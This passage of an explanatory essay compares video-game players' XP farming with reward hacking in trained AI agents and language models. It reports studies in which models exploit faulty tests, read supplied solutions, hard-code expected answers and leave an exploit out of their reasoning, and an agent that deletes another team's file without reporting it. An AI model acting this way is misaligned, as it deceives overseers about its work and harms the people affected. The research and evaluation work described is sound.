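Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it was shown an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. Hu and colleagues had found that an earlier version of Opus, 4.7, copied exploits readily, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. A model's resistance to cheating in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that another model from the same company will resist, or that it will resist when the flaw is of a different kind.

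### Does it help to warn a model about the flaw?

In the game tests by Roth, Samanta and colleagues, all five models cheated less when their instructions forbade hacking, although such a warning could have encouraged cheating by drawing attention to a flaw. None of the warnings ended cheating completely. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under this pressure.

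A later study, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), varied how much the warning revealed. For each of 89 practical computing tasks, the researchers put the solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open. They counted opening the folder as hacking.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
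| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| There may be an information leak; don't exploit it | 5.7% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Don't open files with solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this particular folder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, more specific warnings worked better. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more often after the vaguest warning than after none, as would be expected if the warning had alerted it to the exploit. But there were fewer than 90 runs of each kind, so the rise could be due to chance. In one run with the vaguest warning, the model's reasoning included a discussion of whether using the supplied solution counted as an exploit, which ended by calling it "valid problem-solving".

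Some of the fall may reflect clearer rules rather than greater restraint. The researchers say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. An agent with no other warning could reasonably have taken the files for reference material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This counted as a hack, but it is very different from hiding an exploit from the person who set the task.

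Specific warnings can also cover only the flaws developers know about, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni consider the vaguest warning the most realistic. With that warning, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 still hacked in about one run in six.

### How often do current models cheat?

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

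| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The figures vary widely even within one company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%.

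These rates don't show whether knowing about a grader makes cheating more likely, because Gray Swan compared different models rather than the same model with and without that knowledge. Gray Swan also counts more than fooling a grader as cheating. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

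A model that rarely hacks on one test may hack often on another. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two existing tests of reward hacking. Each model hacked at least 78% of the tasks on one test and no more than 2% on the other. Measured rates can also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations. This monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the rates it finds as lower bounds.

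## How far does the comparison between players and learning systems hold?

Players who farm and agents that hack their rewards fit the same formal description. Both can follow many policies. A scoring rule gives each policy π an expected total, J₁(π), and the designer's true objective gives it another value, J₂(π). A search process tries policies and moves towards those with a higher J₁. An algorithm does this searching in training, while in a game thousands of players do it and copy whatever scores well.

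This description leaves out why players and agents search. It can explain why they fail in similar ways, but it can't show whether they are alike in other ways.

### Four kinds of failure

J₁ and J₂ can diverge for several reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, which Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates with height and basketball skill.

In the *regressional* kind, selecting for a high value of the proxy also selects for whatever else is mixed into it. The best basketball player is only 6 feet 3, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. In the *extremal* kind, the proxy reaches values at which the usual relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk. In the *causal* kind, someone changes one quantity to try to change another that is only correlated with it, as when a person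 takes up basketball to grow taller. In the *adversarial* kind, people with their own aims exploit the proxy, as when would-be professionals lie about their height.

| Kind | Game case | Machine case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high rank in Battlefield 6 reflects free time as well as skill | The best of several NetHack runs owes part of its result to luck |
| Extremal | Civilization 3 players cut down and replant the same forests again and again | A language model pads its mathematics with empty steps |
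| Causal | A double-XP token raises a player's rank without improving their play | A NetHack agent hallucinates until another monster looks like the Oracle |
| Adversarial | Developers release fake games on Steam to collect trading cards | A coding model exploits a faulty test and leaves this out of its reasoning |

Some of these cases belong to two kinds. The padded solution is extremal because ordinary solutions never contain so many empty steps, and causal because adding the steps raises the score without improving the reasoning.

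Causal and adversarial failures are harder to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure causal if the designer's own action produces it, and adversarial if another party with different goals does. They call one kind of adversarial failure a cobra effect, after a story that the British in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Most farming in games is of this type, because players respond to the designer's incentives for their own reasons.

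The NetHack agent also raised its score without doing the task, but whether that makes it an adversary depends on whether it has goals. If it is only a tool that the trainer uses to search for high reward, the failure is causal. The same behaviour can therefore be classified differently in a player and in a machine. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises a related objection, that "adversarial" is a very broad category and the only one defined by agents instead of statistics, though its author is now less concerned about the second point.

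### Skill, free time and bots

The regressional kind is the easiest to work out with numbers. Suppose that a player's XP is the sum of skill and free time, measured in the same units. The two are unrelated, vary equally from player to player and follow a normal distribution. If a player has 2 points more XP than average, the best guess is that the player is 1 point above average in each, because skill and free time contribute equally to differences in XP.

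Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If a player's XP is x points above average, the expected skill above average is

x × Var(skill) / (Var(skill) + Var(free time)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity is spread. If free time has three times the variance of skill, we should expect the same player to be only half a point above average in skill.

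This is a mild failure. XP exaggerates the player's skill, but more XP still means more expected skill, so a captain who knows nothing else about the players should pick the one with the most XP. Garrabrant calls the regressional kind the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is also the easiest to overcome, since ordinary statistics can correct the overestimate.

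The correction works less well when extreme values are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies proxies that equal the goal plus some error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the harm is weak. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top scores, a higher proxy value can go with a lower goal value.

Bots can cause this. Suppose a very small number of accounts use a bot that adds 50 XP, and their owners are no more skilled than anyone else. An account 2 points above average almost certainly has no bot, and its expected skill is 1 point above average. An account 50 points above average almost certainly has one, but its expected skill is only average. So a captain who picked from the very top of the list would do worse than one who picked from a little above the middle.

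### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

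In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair. The proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms (1 point against 0), while the owner prefers the other two rooms (2 against 1).

A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, because switching to a set with a higher proxy score can't make the owner worse off.

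The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The first scores 1 point a day on the proxy and the second averages 0.9, but the owner gets 1 point a day from the first and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When all random (*stochastic*) policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value. Limiting the agent to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help.

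The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. They then share a best policy and a worst one, and the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which to follow. Suppose also that some other policy, under the proxy, is worth as much as a 60% chance of the best policy, but under the true reward is worth only as much as a 40% chance. Switching to this policy from a fair coin toss between the best and worst would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. The pair would be hackable, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies alike.

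Training can optimize some proxies very hard without spoiling the result. In the board game Go, for example, a reward for winning is very close to the true objective. Dharna and colleagues recount how the program AlphaGo, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, placed a stone on the fifth line in a way that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

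For most other proxies, the theorem is a weak warning, because it concerns only whether a harmful switch exists, and an agent may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that it also counts switches nobody would worry about. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change while earning few dishwashing points, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover such a policy. If there are only finitely many policies, nontrivial safe proxies always exist.

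*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive. It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never related to the goal, and it bases its own on correlation with the true reward. This is closer to how people talk about games. They wouldn't say that players had ruined levels as a measure of skill if the game had assigned levels at random.

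Players can mix strategies too, so almost any XP rule is hackable in this sense. The theorem applies equally to D&D and CoastRunners, and it can't explain why players and agents exploited some rules much more than others.

### How quality rises and falls

To see how much harm a proxy does, researchers have to measure the true objective while something optimises the proxy. This is expensive when the true objective is human approval, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They treated its scores as the truth and called it the *gold* model. As proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer.

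The researchers optimised against each proxy using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from where they started. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score then followed these formulas:

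best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α (alpha) describes the early gains and β (beta) how quickly the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
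| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing the best of ten answers gives most of the benefit, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from ten. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, so they didn't just fit a curve to results they already had.

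Regressional failure can't explain the fall, because the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score when errors are normally distributed. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the proxy's training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length has stopped helping. The decline was slower with larger proxies. The language model's size made little difference to when the score peaked, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

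The gold model is a stand-in for people, so these experiments don't measure any gap between it and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

They found that more training data made a proxy safer but had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence that the trainer allows. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

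√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. If the trainer allows too little change, the model uses only some of the proxy's information. Allowing more change than the data support brings no further benefit and risks harm.

The researchers tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They increased the data, M, 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, which raises √log M by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so that experiment hardly separates the two, though tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. Growth in proportion to M accounted for only 57.1%. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

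A game designer would need a second score, measuring what players get out of the game, to draw such a curve. Johnson's description of easy rewards that feel good at first and then become a grind matches the curve's shape, but he had no such score.

### What the player brings to the game

Manheim notes that discussions of Goodhart's law usually assume that the designer has a coherent goal, whereas a committee may want several incompatible things. Game designers use XP to record accomplishment, grant power and keep people playing, and these aims can conflict. When they do, there may be no single second score, J₂, for the players to lower.

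A trained agent's own preferences don't normally enter into J₂ either. The owner of the cleaning robot wants a clean house, whether or not the robot likes cleaning. Players are different, because the game is partly for them. Lecomte enjoyed jumping around Oblivion to raise his Acrobatics, and his enjoyment is part of what a designer should want from the game. So a designer has to know how the farmers feel about a farm to judge it, while a trainer can judge the boat in CoastRunners by watching where it goes.

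Players also usually know what the designer intended. The people who covered Civilization maps with tiny cities knew that they were breaking the game. The CoastRunners agent's only guidance was the score, which didn't reward finishing the race, so nothing in its training taught it that finishing was the goal. A simple agent of this kind can't knowingly go against the designer's intent.

XP is also useful to players in a way that reward isn't to an agent. Gaining levels makes later fights easier, so a player has a reason to stop farming once the character is strong enough. An agent can't save or spend its reward, which the training algorithm uses only to adjust the policy.

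### Does a trained agent want reward?

People who farm slimes usually want the XP. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it is generally a mistake to assume an agent wants its reward in the same way.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. He thinks training is unlikely to produce one, because reward mostly strengthens whatever led to it. His example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If few of those thoughts were about reward, the person becomes keener on pizza and friends, but not much keener on reward itself.

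He then imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that had come to care about tidying would have a reason to leave the button alone.

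Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours robots that seek out red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

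If Turner is right, players and simple agents should behave differently when a farm stops giving rewards. Destiny players wanted the loot, so they moved to other caves soon after Bungie slowed down the first one. A boat that had only learned to circle a lagoon would presumably keep circling if the targets became worthless, until further training changed its policy. The argument doesn't affect J₁ and J₂, because the definition of hackability doesn't depend on what an agent wants.

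Others have disputed how broadly Turner's claim applies. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some theorems prove that certain algorithms must end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner answers that these theorems require an agent to explore far more thoroughly than it could in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He later limited his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model for planning ahead.

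The 2022 essay also left open what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward, so further training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner has since said that, for this reason, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. In his view, a model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution, but this doesn't prove that it cares about the reward.

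### Goals that people choose

Wanting points also means something unusual in a game. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers could put the ball in the hole by hand, but they accept the harder method of using clubs because it makes the activity possible.

This helps explain why farming can spoil a game even when it breaks no rules. The player still pursues the official goal but has removed most of the obstacles that made it worth pursuing. Suits probably wouldn't have called an agent's training a game, because the agent never agreed to the obstacles and can't decide that an easier route would defeat the purpose.

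C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, builds on Suits's work by separating the *goal* of a game, such as winning, from the player's *purpose*, such as an enjoyable evening. *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a reader's notes on his 2026 book, describes two ways of playing that follow from this distinction. In *achievement play*, people play because they value winning, while in *striving play* they take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A striving player can try hard to win a card game and, an hour later, not mind having lost.

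Thi Nguyen's book *The Score* asks why scoring systems bring so much joy in games and why we end up playing "somebody else's game", a phrase that the University of Utah's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026) helps to place in his wider work. Part of the answer, according to the reader's notes, is that people can leave a game but can't easily opt out of a school grade or a performance rating. Nguyen calls it *value capture* when people start with rich values of their own and let a simple, often numerical version take over. For example, a student who came to university out of curiosity may end up caring mainly about grades.

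Nguyen objects more to who sets the score than to scores themselves. In an Audible interview, *Once you know "The Score," you'll see it everywhere*, he worries that people stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them. He told the magazine Prospect that gamification is "just one head of the hydra" of bureaucracy, a point that Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* describes as the book's real insight.

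A captured person is more like a trained agent than a striving player is, because the score has changed what the person aims at. But unlike a simple agent, the person had other values first and may recover them. Evidence from GitHub suggests this can happen quickly, since many developers gave up their streaks once the counters were gone. Those who stopped soon after 100 days seem to have taken on a temporary goal, which is different from lasting capture.

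Nguyen's argument applies to machine learning because a system's data limits what it can take into account. The University of Utah gives the example of software that predicts students' success. If the software optimises for graduation rates, it can't take account of growth in curiosity or creativity, because the institution's own scoring system didn't record them.

### Where language models fall

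Language models fall somewhere between human players and simpler learning systems such as the CoastRunners agent. That agent could not receive instructions, whereas language models can often describe the intended goal and respond when someone spells it out. Specific warnings nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but vague ones did not.

A model that understands the goal may still miss it for different reasons. It may have misread what the rules allow, or it may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, such as hard-coding the expected answers to a faulty test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classes such rote patterns as reward hacking but distinguishes them from a third possibility, that the model aims at reward or at being selected. The model resembles a player who wants XP only in this third case.

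Some evidence suggests that models do think about their graders. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that several leading models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader wanted, without any special prompting. In one example, a model filling in a survey wrote that it had to decide what to answer "to maximize final reward". It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it is hard to tell what it meant. A student who talks about getting full marks may likewise care about the marks, or may just mean doing the work well.

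OpenAI considers such reasoning a poor way to measure reward-seeking, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A model that seeks the grader's approval might want it for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Similarly, some players farm XP because they like to see the number rise, and others because they want a character strong enough for the next dungeon.

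Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a better test. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval will behave the same as one that pursues the task. The researchers therefore train the model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model then acts on those beliefs instead of doing the task, it was pursuing the grader's approval.

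The same method would show which players jump only for the points. If the makers of Oblivion announced that jumping no longer raised the Acrobatics skill, those players would stop, while people who liked jumping would carry on.

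## Which repairs from game design carry over to training?

In his Game Developer column, Johnson explains why covering the map with tiny cities was effective in the early Civilization games and how his team ended the practice in Civilization 4.

Each citizen works one tile of land near the city, and every city also works the tile it stands on without needing a citizen. A hundred citizens therefore work 150 tiles if they live in 50 cities of 2, but only 105 if they live in 5 cities of 20, so a player always gained by founding one more city.

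Civilization 4 charged upkeep for each city, at a rate that rose with the total number of cities. Suppose that a player with m cities pays 0.02 × m tiles' worth of output for each of them. (This rate is invented.) A hundred citizens then produce 100 + m − 0.02m²:

| Cities | Tiles worked | Upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0.5 | 104.5 |
| 25 | 125 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 100 |

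A flat fee would have been a cruder repair, because founding more cities would still have been worthwhile if the fee were less than one tile per city, and never worthwhile if it were more. The rising fee makes another city a good idea in some situations and a bad one in others, which Johnson considers the best kind of decision to give a player.

The upkeep did remove a strategy that some people liked. One reader of the column had covered the map in Alpha Centauri to avoid micromanagement, looking after four or five good cities and ignoring more than 200 others.

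### Charging a model for distance

Trainers often penalize a model for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. Like the upkeep, the penalty grows as the model moves further away.

The Minecraft agent that made diamond pickaxes trained with such a penalty. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that without it, progress stalled after 100,000 of about 1.3 million episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The paper suggests that the agent forgot skills it had learned from videos. While it was being rewarded for chopping wood, it lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe before it had a chance to use that ability. The penalty clearly helped, but it did so by preserving skills, so this result is not evidence that it prevents reward hacking.

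A small calculation suggests when it would. Suppose that an exploit earns 1 point, that everything else earns 0, and that the trainer charges c points per unit of KL divergence. If the starting model uses the exploit with probability p, the policy with the highest reward after the charge uses it with probability

p × e^(1/c) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/c)).

With c = 0.15, an exploit that the starting model tries once in 10,000 attempts rises to about 7% of attempts, and one that it tries once in 100 rises to 89%. The penalty holds back exploits that the model would rarely try, but does little about those it has already learned, such as the ones described in the training text of Hu and colleagues' models. It would hold back a correct solution just as much if that solution earned the same 1 point and the model rarely found it.

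Penalties can also push players from one bad tactic into another. Gallant's *Thwarting Boring Tactics* describes how Naughty Dog's shooting games discourage players from staying behind one piece of cover. If a player remains in a small area too long, an enemy throws a grenade, and enemies aim better the longer they know where the player is. Gallant found that players might then charge straight at the enemies instead, which bypasses the fight in a different way. The studio therefore had to penalize charging too. An enemy within about 15 metres becomes almost perfectly accurate when the player runs at it, and a hit knocks the player backwards.

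Training has the same weakness. When a trainer stops one exploit from earning a high score, the algorithm moves towards whatever now scores highest, which may be another exploit.

### Surplus production

Civilization used to discard any research beyond what a technology required. If a technology needed 100 units, a player producing 21 per turn took five turns, the same as a player producing 20, and lost the extra 5 units. Players learned to adjust their taxes just before finishing a technology so that the surplus became gold. Food and production worked similarly, so careful players had a reason to rearrange the citizens of every city on every turn.

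Civilization 4 put the surplus towards the next technology, building or citizen. This seems worth copying wherever it fits, because it removed the reason for a chore without punishing anyone.

The NetHack competition had a comparable flaw. It ranked by median score, so extra points in a game that was already going well did not count. Ranking by the mean would have counted every point, but it might also have encouraged the reckless diving that Klissarov and colleagues saw in an agent trained on average score.

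Carrying over a surplus can create a loophole in a game too. Suppose a city builds walls at double speed and needs 1 more hammer to finish them. It produces 20 hammers, which the bonus doubles to 40, and the 39 left over go towards a library that should get no bonus. The designer would have to convert the surplus back to its ordinary value before carrying it over.

### Fixing the dice

Players who can save a game can also reload it after bad luck. If a battle has a 30% chance of success, a player willing to try it ten times has about a 97% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Johnson says that this reloading could make Civilization extremely slow to play.

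Civilization 3 stored its *random seed*, the number from which a program calculates its dice rolls, in the saved game, so a battle replayed from a save ended the same way every time. Some players were glad to be rid of the temptation to reload until they won. Others missed the trick, and a few thought the game was cheating when it repeated a defeat. The team made the feature optional and left the fixed seed on by default.

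Johnson concluded that a designer can't go wrong by giving players control. A reader objected that options can require people to make decisions they don't understand, and Johnson replied that he had put this option on the advanced setup screen for that reason.

Even with a fixed seed, reloading lets players learn results in advance. A player who knows that an attack will fail can go back and call it off. If the result depends on the order of events, the player can also use up the bad roll on a fight that doesn't matter.

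This repair backfires in training, because a learning agent replays its task so many times that it can memorise the answer to a fixed seed. Whidden's Pokémon agent did this when it found a series of button presses that guaranteed a catch. Developers who want an agent to learn a general skill therefore need to vary the task more. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes a contest in which entrants trained agents to find a diamond in Minecraft. Every episode began at a random place in a randomly generated world, so no fixed list of actions would have worked.

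Making the repair optional has no useful counterpart in training either. Johnson did it because players disagreed about what was fun. An agent that could choose between two rules would learn to choose the one that gave more reward.

### Limits on repeated rewards

Some players of Naughty Dog's The Last of Us never use their supplies because supplies are scarce. The simplest remedy was a low limit on how much a character can carry. Players at the limit have to leave behind any more ammunition they find, so they lose nothing by firing some. Each weapon has its own ammunition, which also gives players a reason to use all their weapons.

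A form of diminishing returns worked less well. The studio tried placing fewer items in front of players who already carried a lot, but this confirmed the players' belief that supplies were running out. The studio kept the effect small. For the sequel, it found that giving extra supplies to players who had very few did more to prevent hoarding. These appeared only between fights, so that players could not waste ammunition and expect more straight away.

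Metal Gear Solid V, a stealth game, makes a tactic less effective when players rely on it. If they often attack at night, guards begin to carry night-vision goggles and fire flares. If they prefer open assaults, guards put on body armour. Players will probably respond by rotating between tactics, which is what the designers wanted.

Diminishing returns have worked in training as well. Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack agent stopped getting stuck in loops once each repeat of a message earned much less reward than the one before.

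The strictest limit is to give each reward only once. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) explains that the standard Minecraft diamond task rewards an agent the first time it obtains each item on the way to the diamond. The agent can't earn more reward by repeatedly collecting wood. It also has no reason to delay finding the diamond, which ends the episode, because the earlier items give no further reward.

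But some repetition is necessary. An iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, and under the standard rule the second and third earn nothing. The 2021 paper therefore rewarded each item until the agent had as many as it needed, much as *Video PreTraining* did. This makes a little farming possible again. If a program counted how often the agent picked up a log, rather than the most logs it had held at once, the agent could fill its quota by dropping and retrieving the same log.

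One-time rewards also don't prevent false successes, because a single false success is enough to collect the reward. Players of Team Fortress 2 staged achievements that could be earned only once, and the phantom crafting table in Minecraft earned its single point even though it wasn't a real table. A coding model needs to get past a faulty test only once per problem. Caps and one-time rewards therefore carry over well as repairs for loops, but they are nearly useless against an exploit that collects the whole reward in one step.

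### Paying for quests instead of kills

In September 2012, the studio Obsidian was crowdfunding a role-playing game that became *Pillars of Eternity*. The designer Tim Cain promised in *Update #7* (2012) that players who avoided combat would level up just as fast, because the game would give rewards "for your accomplishments, not for your body count".

Josh Sawyer, who led the design, gave his reasons in an interview, *Sawyerism Distilled*. He wanted most or all XP to come from quests, steps within quests, and challenges such as exploration, so that players could solve a problem by fighting, talking or sneaking. If fighting earned more XP, the game would discourage talking and sneaking. He also didn't want enemies to carry all the best equipment, since that would restore the incentive to fight.

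XP for kills had another drawback. In older games, players earned the most XP by completing a quest and then killing everybody involved, as one player explained in a forum discussion between Namutree and PrimeHydra (2014) and others. Some players saw no harm in this. One argued in the thread *Are you for or against gaining experience points only for completing objectives?* that the player, not the developer, should decide whether slaughtering a town after saving it was "degenerate". In the thread's poll, 452 people were for awarding XP only for objectives, 217 were against and 105 were indifferent, though the voters were forum members rather than a fair sample of players.

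Opponents worried that quest XP would make fighting pointless. A critic in the thread where SqueakyCat (2013) posted quoted George Ziets, another game developer, in their signature. Ziets said the lack of rewards for killing made him want to avoid combat, which he called the core activity of the game. Under the new rule, the efficient player skips every fight that the quest doesn't require. The designers had intended to allow this, but perhaps not to make it always the best choice.

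Obsidian compromised, and by late 2014 the game gave some XP for exploring and for filling in a *bestiary*, an illustrated guide to monsters that grows as the player kills them. To keep this under control, Sawyer set a fixed XP total for each tier of quests and divided it among them, so that 28 quests sharing 1,000 XP would give about 36 on average. He subtracted the exploration and bestiary XP from the quest total. Players could choose how to earn XP, but every source was limited, and in testing they stayed within one level of the designers' target.

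The bestiary capped the XP players could earn from killing each type of creature. Hogfather (2015) explained to a puzzled player that a creature might be worth 245 XP in all, after which further kills earned nothing. Some players aimed to collect the full amount for every creature. In a thread by constantine and Hiro Protagonist II (2014), one planned to record where every creature lived, work out the best route for collecting all the kill XP, and note which creatures could be avoided on later playthroughs.

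Players also argued about XP for picking locks and disarming traps (Sensuki and Stun, 2014). Sensuki wanted both awards removed, but Stun thought traps were a real danger and that disarming them deserved a reward. Such awards can favour one solution over another. In the older games, a thief who picked a lock earned more XP than a wizard who opened it by magic, although both got the party through the door.

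The finished game only partly kept Cain's promise, since changing the XP rule didn't change what there was for players to do. According to PC Gamer's *Why too much combat hurts great RPGs*, quests gave the most XP, but enemies still dropped items to sell, and the levels contained many fights that players couldn't avoid. In two dungeons, players could negotiate with the leaders of a spider-headed people, but only after killing a room full of their giant spiders. The game's achievement for finishing with fewer than 175 kills was difficult to earn.

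The same repair in training is to reward outcomes. Its main difficulty is that an agent must reach the outcome before it can learn from the reward. Human players can read a quest description and head in roughly the right direction, but the Minecraft agent that began with random actions never learned to collect logs reliably, even though its reward covered every step towards a pickaxe. Rewarding each item on the way is close to Sawyer's reward for steps within a quest. Training also has a counterpart to the fixed budget. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues capped a model's reward for partial progress at a quarter of a point, so that it could never approach the full point for finishing.

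Rewarding an outcome moves the problem to the check that decides whether the outcome has occurred. An agent rewarded for finding the Oracle in NetHack gains nothing by farming monsters, but it has a reason to make its character hallucinate, because another monster can then look like the Oracle and pass the check.

### Tests that training never sees

A trainer can limit the damage from a faulty reward by stopping early. On Gao and colleagues' curves, stopping near the peak of the true score would have kept most of the benefit. But the proxy score kept rising after that peak, so the trainer can't use it to decide when to stop and needs a second measure that the training doesn't reward.

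Hu and colleagues used a faulty grader and a stricter one. The faulty grader ran a model's files inside a standard testing program. A model could pass by ending the program early with a signal of success, by returning an object that counted as equal to any answer, or by adding a settings file that changed failures to passes in the report. The stricter grader blocked all three methods by running the solution separately and comparing its answers as plain text.

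When the instructions described the exploits, the models' pass rate on the faulty grader rose during training, while their pass rate on the stricter grader stayed near zero. Someone who saw only the faulty grader's results would have thought the models were learning to program.

The stricter grader could also be gamed. In runs where the models had learned about the flaws from documents, two models sometimes passed it, mostly by writing the expected answers into their code. This worked on both graders because they used the same test inputs. Tests with new inputs should catch it.

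For game studios, the equivalent of a held-out test is any figure that players earn nothing by raising, such as the load on EA's servers during the Battlefield 6 farms. Such measures stay useful only while nobody optimises them. If a trainer runs 50 versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the held-out test, the choice favours versions that happen to exploit the test's flaws, even if the test is kept hidden from the model.

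### Review of finished work

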